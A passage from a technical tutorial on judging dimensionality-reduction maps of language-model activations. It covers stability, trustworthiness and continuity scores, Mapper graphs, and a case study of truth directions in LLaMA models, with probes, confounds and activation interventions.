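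They propose giving each point its median position across the aligned runs, so that nobody has to choose one map. The median can still be a position the point never had in any run. If a prompt lands at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5) in three runs, the median of each coordinate puts it at (1, 1). Points may also seem unstable because whole clusters have changed places, even if each point keeps the same neighbours. Counting how many neighbours each prompt keeps between runs would help distinguish these points from ones whose neighbours change.

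A pattern that stays stable across runs can still be an artifact. Nylund and colleagues applied UMAP to random points from a three-dimensional Gaussian, which has one dense centre and no clusters. The maps showed spurious denser and sparser regions, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. UMAP was fitting chance clumps in one sample, which stay the same when only the seed changes.

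To detect spurious patterns, the researchers changed the data before each run, either by adding noise or by leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced these patterns with little effect on the usual quality scores. Larger changes made the maps worse at showing local neighbourhoods but often better at showing clusters and overall layout. With 350 prompts, one could fit 50 maps to random samples of 315 and count how often two prompts from the same apparent cluster land close together.

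Resampling can't remove a confound such as prompt length, however, because it is present in every sample.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two widely used scores compare each point's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the full space. Trustworthiness penalizes false neighbours and continuity penalizes missing ones. Van der Hoorn and colleagues classify both as local scores that don't use labels.

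Let n be the number of prompts and k the number of neighbours to check, with k smaller than n/2. Trustworthiness is

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

The second sum covers only the false neighbours of prompt i, which are the prompts among its k nearest on the map but not in the full space. The rank rᵢⱼ is prompt j's position when the other prompts are ordered by their distance from i in the full space, nearest first. A false neighbour ranked 40th therefore counts for more than one ranked 11th.

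Continuity has the same form with the two spaces swapped:

C(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − k)

The second sum covers each prompt j that is among i's k nearest in the full space but not on the map, and sᵢⱼ is j's rank on the map. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

Six activations with three numbers each show how this works. The map keeps the first two numbers and drops the third:

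| Prompt | Activation | Position on the map | Nearest on the map | True rank of that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | Q | 4 |
| Q | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1) | P | 4 |
| A | (3, 0, 5) | (3, 0) | B | 1 |
| B | (4, 0, 5) | (4, 0) | A | 1 |
| C | (6, 0, 5) | (6, 0) | B | 1 |
| D | (20, 0, 5) | (20, 0) | C | 1 |

With n = 6 and k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 2 / (6 × 8) = 1/24. P and Q are each other's nearest neighbour on the map but only fourth-nearest in the original space, so each adds a penalty of 4 − 1 = 3. Trustworthiness is therefore 1 − 6/24 = 0.75.

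Continuity is higher, at 1 − 2/24 = 0.92. The true nearest neighbour of both P and Q is A, which comes second for each on the map, so P and Q each add a penalty of 1. The map places two distant prompts close together without moving either far down the other prompts' lists of neighbours.

A random arrangement has an average trustworthiness of exactly 0.5 in this example and about 0.5 in larger examples with small k, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between chance and perfection. This baseline is useful because, as van der Hoorn and colleagues point out, quality scores help compare maps but are hard to interpret for a single map.

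The result also depends on k, and there is no clear rule for whether k should match UMAP's number of neighbours. Reporting the scores for 5, 15 and 50 neighbours shows whether the map preserves small or large neighbourhoods better. Scikit-learn's `trustworthiness` function computes the first score, and swapping the activations and map coordinates in its arguments gives continuity.

### What a single average hides

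If all six prompts had a false nearest neighbour at true rank 2, the total penalty would again be 6 and trustworthiness again 0.75. A map with two serious errors can therefore get the same score as one with a small error at every point.

The problem gets worse with more prompts. Suppose a map of 700 prompts is perfect except for 14, whose 15 nearest neighbours on the map are all false and have an average true rank of 350. Trustworthiness for k = 15 is still 0.99. If those 14 prompts form the cluster that a paper is about, the score is a very misleading measure of the finding's reliability.

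The remedy is to calculate a separate score for each prompt by dropping the sum over i and the n in front of k from the formula. In the six-prompt example, P and Q score 0.25 and the others score 1, so the average is 0.75. In the larger example, the 14 misplaced prompts would score about 0.5 each, and a histogram of the scores would make them easy to spot.

Neighbourhood scores also can't detect exaggerated clusters. Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the order of any point's neighbours, so the two datasets with silhouette scores of 0.67 and 0.04 would have the same trustworthiness and continuity for any given map. The scores don't penalize fitting noise either, since a map that accurately reproduces chance neighbours gets a high score. The distances within and between clusters in the full space are therefore worth showing next to these scores.

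### Marking unreliable points

An interactive map can show these errors where they occur. Colour usually represents the labels, so a thick outline or lower opacity is better for marking prompts with low trustworthiness. A separate mark for low continuity shows that some of a prompt's true neighbours are elsewhere on the map. Clicking on the prompt could draw lines to them, as in LayerFlow.

Variation between runs needs its own display, because a point can be in the same wrong place every time. Nylund and colleagues tried five:

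- A median map, with colour showing how much each point moves. This is easy to read but doesn't show where the points go.
- Several maps side by side, from the most typical to the most different. These reveal clusters that split or merge, but following one point is difficult.
- Ellipses around each point's average position. Large ellipses stand out, and the user can compare whole clusters.
- Lines between each point's positions in successive runs. These show how the unstable points move.
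- A density plot of all positions from all runs, which shows the stable clusters but loses the individual points.

With a few hundred prompts, showing ellipses only when the user selects a group would avoid clutter. Ellipses work badly for a prompt that alternates between two clusters, because its ellipse covers the empty space between them and is centred where the prompt rarely lands. Showing the prompt's actual positions as small dots would solve this. Nylund and colleagues didn't test whether any of these displays help people draw better conclusions.

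### Graphs built from full-space clusters

Another option is to replace the scatterplot with a graph that gets its groups from the full space. A method called Mapper does this in four steps:

1. Give each activation a single number, such as its length.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals.
3. Cluster the activations in each interval, using distances in the full space.
4. Draw one node per cluster, and link two nodes if they have activations in common.

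Only the nodes and links carry information, so two nodes that happen to be close together on the screen aren't false neighbours. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues) applies this kind of graph to token activations from BERT and related models, and uses a language model to describe what the texts in a node or a connected group have in common.

The number of intervals affects the result. Yan and colleagues looked at three roles (SocialRel, Originator and Agent) in the last layer of a BERT model trained to classify the roles of words such as "from" and "my". With 20 intervals, all three roles were in one connected group. With 50, Originator separated from the other two, and with 80, all three were almost completely separate. A user who saw only one of these graphs could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the model distinguishes the roles.

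The written explanations have a consistency score, which measures how similar an explanation stays when the texts change slightly. In a study with experts, one participant examined two groups of sentences containing the word "resource". The tool described one group as about "abundance or lack" and the other as about "scarcity", with a score of 0.92. The expert objected that lack and scarcity mean nearly the same thing and that the score could be misleading. The expert thought instead that one group was about island countries and the other about countries on land, but the second group also included islands. Across 26 such episodes, experts accepted the tool's explanation 19 times and rejected it three times, though their agreement doesn't show that the explanations were correct.

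*TopoMap* (Doraiswamy, Tierny and colleagues, 2020) keeps the scatterplot and still guarantees one property of the full space. Suppose we link all points closer together than some distance, then gradually increase that distance. Separate groups merge one after another, and TopoMap places the points so that the same groups merge at the same distances on the map as in the full space. For the data with distances of 10.05 within clusters and 10.44 between them, the map would therefore show two barely separated groups. The gap between two groups is meaningful on this map, but other distances can still be wrong, so the arrangement of points within a group may not be meaningful.

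## Testing a pattern seen on a map: true and false statements

Stability checks and quality scores help establish whether a group of prompts is real, but not why the prompts belong together. Marks and Tegmark faced this question when true and false statements formed separate clusters on their maps. The clusters might reflect truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as how often a city and a country appear together in text.

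### The explorer and the revised paper

The study exists in two versions that use different models, so a finding from one doesn't automatically hold for the other.

| | Interactive explorer | 2024 revision of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-2-7B, 13B and 70B |
| Token | Final full stop | Final punctuation mark |
| Layer | Mostly 12 | 15 for most maps of LLaMA-2-13B |
| Evidence | PCA maps | PCA maps, probes and interventions |

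For the revision, Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and token by patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and saved the activations. Then they reran the prompt with "Chicago" instead of "Toronto", replacing one activation at a time with the saved one. If a replacement made the model much more likely to label the false statement TRUE, that activation mattered for the answer.

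Influential activations appeared at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The maps use activations at the statement's final punctuation, taken from the deepest layer where they were influential. In LLaMA-2-70B, activations at this position summarized city statements but not Spanish translations, so a token position that works for one kind of prompt may not work for another.

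In the city dataset, each city appears in one true and one false statement. The wrong countries follow the same frequencies as the right ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. The number comparisons use 51 to 99 without the multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 1,980 ordered pairs. With smaller numbers, number size would have dominated the map, because LLaMA-13B represents the difference between one and ten as much larger than the difference between fifty and sixty.

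These choices make truth easier to see. The maps are therefore weak evidence that truth is a large source of variation in ordinary text.

### What inspection turned up

On the explorer's maps of simple statements, the true ones mostly form one cluster and the false ones another. True and false claims that one number is smaller than another separate less clearly in two dimensions, but better in three. PCA separated the statements without using the true/false labels.

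In the map of "larger than" claims, the two clouds are long and parallel. A statement's position along its cloud seems to reflect the absolute difference between its two numbers, which is 3 for "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one". Marks and Tegmark were surprised that true and false statements separate just as well when the numbers are close as when they are far apart.

Any pair with a large difference contains a number near 51 or 99, so the axis might reflect extreme numbers rather than the size of the difference. Comparing the pair 51 and 61 with the pair 71 and 81 would help distinguish these explanations, because the numbers in each pair differ by 10 but only the first pair includes an extreme number.

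Among the conjunctions, which join two city statements with "and", one group lies slightly apart from the rest. Marks and Tegmark found that the two halves of these statements name the same country. Many of the statements mention China or India, but only because those are the most common countries in the dataset. If 20% of city statements named China, 10% named India and 70 other countries had 1% each, China and India would account for 88% of the conjunctions that name one country twice. To test whether the repeated country defines the group, rather than China and India themselves, one can check a conjunction about two French cities, which should be in the group, and one about a Chinese and an Indian city, which should not.

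Conjunctions also separated into true and false four layers later than single city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because the model builds composite concepts from simpler ones. How they made the dataset may also contribute to the delay. To get equal numbers of true and false conjunctions, they made each half true with a probability of 1/√2, or 71%. About 83% of the false conjunctions therefore contain one true half, which could make the gap between true and false smaller and harder to see at first. Training a probe at each layer would show whether the information really arrives later.

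### Adding "not"

On a joint map at layer 12, the line from false to true for negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", ran roughly at right angles to the line for the original statements. In earlier layers, the two lines pointed in opposite directions. The revised paper reports the same rotation in LLaMA-2-13B and adds that the lines align in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suspect a confound that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. One candidate is how closely the city and country in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, so association is high in true statements like "Paris is in France" but also in false negated ones like "Paris is not in France."

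A calculation shows how this could produce all three arrangements. Suppose truth shifts true statements by t and false ones by −t along one direction, while association shifts statements by a or −a along a perpendicular direction. The step from the average false statement to the average true one is then (2t, 2a) for the original statements and (2t, −2a) for the negated ones.

| Truth (t) | Association (a) | Original statements | Negated statements | Angle between the steps |
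|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (2, 6) | (2, −6) | 143° |
| 2 | 2 | (4, 4) | (4, −4) | 90° |
| 3 | 1 | (6, 2) | (6, −2) | 37° |

The rotation on the maps could therefore come from the truth component growing and the association component shrinking, even if neither component's direction changes. Pooling equal numbers of original and negated statements should remedy this, because in the calculation association then averages out and the contrast direction points along truth alone.

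Model size had a similar effect on number comparisons. In LLaMA-2-7B, a joint map of "larger" and "smaller" claims grouped them by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true claims separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" claims. In the 70B model, both kinds of claim separated in the same direction.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that two directions are needed. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but the true and false sides swap when "not" is added.

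Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how much this picture depends on the layer. They trained probes on city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new city statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated ones was about 0, meaning they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels swapped.

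At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained the larger share. Someone who mapped only city statements at layer 7 could see two clean clusters and call the axis "truth", but negated statements would land on the wrong sides.

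### Borrowing axes from the city statements

The explorer also includes more varied statements that other researchers had collected. True and false statements in this group separate poorly on the group's own principal components because those components capture larger differences, such as the templates of the company claims.

The city statements all share a template, so truth can be one of the largest differences between them. Marks and Tegmark projected the varied statements onto the axes they had fitted to the city statements, and the true and false statements separated better. Differences between templates remain in the full space, but they affect the map only to the extent that they lie along the city axes.

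This gives a better picture and also tests the pattern, because the company statements had no influence on the axes. The test only works if the map maker chooses the axes in advance, since trying axes from ten datasets and showing the best result would make a chance separation much more likely.

However, axes borrowed from another dataset can carry over a confound. "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg" is true, but it also links two names that often occur together. If the city axis partly reflects how often names occur together, it will separate company statements partly on that basis too. Plotting negated company statements on the same axes would help reveal this.

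### Probes on new datasets

A probe may do well on new statements from its own dataset by learning details specific to the topic, so Marks and Tegmark tested each probe on other datasets. One of their methods, which they call a mass-mean probe, uses the contrast direction as a classifier. They also used logistic regression and a method that finds a direction from unlabeled pairs of opposite statements.

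In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" claims classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation claims correctly, whichever method they used. The two topics have few words in common, so shared wording is an unlikely explanation.

Likelihood is a more serious alternative explanation. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.95 for translation claims and 0.85 for city statements. Negation makes the correlation negative, at −0.89 for translations and −0.63 for cities, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

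Marks and Tegmark tested how well likelihood alone could distinguish true statements from false ones by training probes on nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did well on the translation claims, but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is. However, the tests can't distinguish true statements from commonly believed ones, because all the simple statements are uncontroversial.

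Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input can already predict, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the whole input. The share of this range that a probe covers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When Garg re-tested the truth probes on the translation claims, wording alone gave a score of 0.49 and the activations gave 0.97. If the maximum score is 1, the probe covers 94% of the range between the wording score and the maximum, so wording explains very little of this result.

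Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" was much worse. A classifier using wording alone scored 0.00, and Garg reports scores of 0.07 and 0.55 for activations. A classifier can score 0 if it learns that claims beginning with "ninety-eight" are usually true, because such claims are usually false when the comparison is "smaller than". The activation probe that scored 0.07 made almost the same mistake, which is consistent with the opposite directions on the LLaMA-2-13B map. Good transfer to one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer to another.

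A probe's score can also fall because the data has become less informative. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task and then changed the data. One probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe covered 78% of the range before the change and 82% after it, so the drop came from the data.

Transfer also depends on how much computation a statement requires. Poulis and colleagues tested statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did worse on two operations, and worse still on three. The harder statements were longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

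The maps used the probe direction as one axis and the direction of greatest remaining variance as the other. Together, the two axes captured 34% of the variance on average. True and false statements about the longer lists looked almost indistinguishable, even though the AUROC of 0.82 is well above chance. If both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.82 means their averages are 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is close enough for the points to look thoroughly mixed. The map shows weak separation, but a reader could easily conclude there is none.

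*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, based on a one-layer transformer, for why a model trained to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. In its training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones, so recognising a false statement helped the model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

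Ravfogel and colleagues also found support for this explanation in pretrained language models. If large models learn the distinction this way, a "truth" direction might partly represent how reliable the surrounding text seems. A good test would be to place the same statement after a series of true claims and after a series of false ones.

### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the directions affect the output, Marks and Tegmark gave the LLaMA-2 models two labelled examples and asked them to label a new translation claim. While the model processed the claim, they added the probe's direction to the influential activations at the end of the claim if it was false, or subtracted it if the claim was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the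 probe.

The effect of an intervention is the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that it closes. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.3, the effect is (0.3 + 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

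| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, contrast direction | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negations, contrast direction | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
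| Likely and unlikely text, contrast direction | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13B model, the contrast direction from city statements was far more effective than the one from logistic regression, although the two probes classified translation claims about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore does not reliably show which direction the model uses. Similarly, adding "smaller" claims to the number-comparison training data made the 13B probe more accurate on translations but cut the effect of its contrast direction from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

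The results for the direction derived from likely and unlikely text are harder to interpret. That text was nonfactual and the direction classified truth poorly, yet in the 13B model it closed 70% of the gap for false statements. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation claims. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be much more informative because the truth and likelihood directions should then shift the answer in opposite ways.

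Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in one direction, which changed the model's output but failed their tests of accuracy and transfer. They describe it as causally relevant but noisy. They also found that classifiers with more than two categories did substantially better than probes that only distinguish true from false. Across the methods they compared, the strongest interventions had effects of 0.155 to 0.439 on the paper's own measure.

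An intervention can therefore show that a direction influences the output, but its name still has to come from other evidence.

### When the prompt includes instructions or context

Marks and Tegmark mapped bare statements, but people usually ask a chat model to do something with a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions of the two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular. Probes for differently worded questions had closely aligned directions, so asking the model to evaluate a statement seems to affect the direction more than the exact wording of the question does.

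The two kinds of prompt ended in different tokens, a full stop and a colon. Poulis and colleagues repeated the comparison with both kinds ending in a full stop, and the results were consistent in the layers where truth directions emerge. An axis derived from bare statements may therefore be a bad choice for mapping prompts that ask the model to check a claim.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied what happens when a prompt includes background text. For each statement, they told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another. They subtracted the last-token activation for the false answer from the one for the true answer and called the difference a truth vector. They then measured the angle between each statement's truth vectors with and without the background text.

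In all four models, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones. Similarity peaked near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. Context that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than context that agreed with it.

Adarsh and colleagues also compared relevant context with random text. In Llama's last layer, contradictory context turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. In the two smaller models, relevant context often turned the vector less than random text did, but tended to make it longer.

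These measurements may reveal less about truth than the term "truth vector" suggests. Swapping a statement's true and false labels would reverse its vectors both with and without context, but the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths would stay the same. Strictly speaking, the two measurements describe how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement.

Adarsh and colleagues report that moving activations along these vectors reliably flips the models' outputs. The vectors are therefore relevant to the answer, but the intervention could work by switching the model from supporting to refuting. The separate probes they trained to classify truth are better evidence because those do depend on the labels. The probes' accuracy often peaked in the middle layers.

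### Seven tests in order

The same tests work for other patterns, such as a gap between polite and blunt requests. Most of the tests need only the saved prompts and activations, but changing the wording of prompts or intervening on activations requires running the model again.

1. **Reread the prompts.** List every prompt in the group, along with some similar prompts outside it, and look for an exception to the proposed name. This can rule out names based on a few examples, like "the China and India cluster". It can't rule out a difference that the reader fails to notice.

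2. **Refit the map with new seeds and scaling.** Leave out some of the prompts in each run as well. This can rule out an accident of the layout or a few very long vectors, but not a confound such as the template.

3. **Shuffle the labels.** Repeat every step that used them and measure the gap again, swapping labels only within pairs if the prompts are matched. If none of 999 shuffles produces a gap as large as the real one, the probability of getting one by chance is about 1 in 1,000. This can rule out a gap created by fitting an axis to noise. It also exposes measurements that don't depend on the labels at all, like the angles between truth vectors.

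4. **Fit the axes on one set of prompts and plot another.** Hold out a whole topic or template. A clear gap in the new set rules out an axis that fits only the original prompts. If the gap disappears, the property may still be there along a different direction.

5. **Change the wording.** Negate the statements, replace "larger" with "smaller", or use false statements that sound likely, and write down beforehand where each new prompt should land. This can rule out any confound that the change removes or reverses. For example, points that switch sides when "not" is added without changing the truth value reveal an axis that depends on polarity. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true and should stay on the same side.

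6. **Train a probe in the full space.** Use the same held-out topics, and train a second classifier on word counts alone. A successful probe rules out the idea that overlap on the map means the model lacks the distinction. If the word counts do much worse than the probe, simple differences in vocabulary are an unlikely explanation. A failed probe is inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't find.

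7. **Intervene.** Add the direction to the activations at several strengths and record how the output changes. Then do the same with random directions of equal length and with a direction for the most plausible confound. A much larger effect than random directions produce rules out the possibility that the direction is irrelevant to the output. To rule out the confound as well, the test needs prompts for which the two explanations predict different answers.
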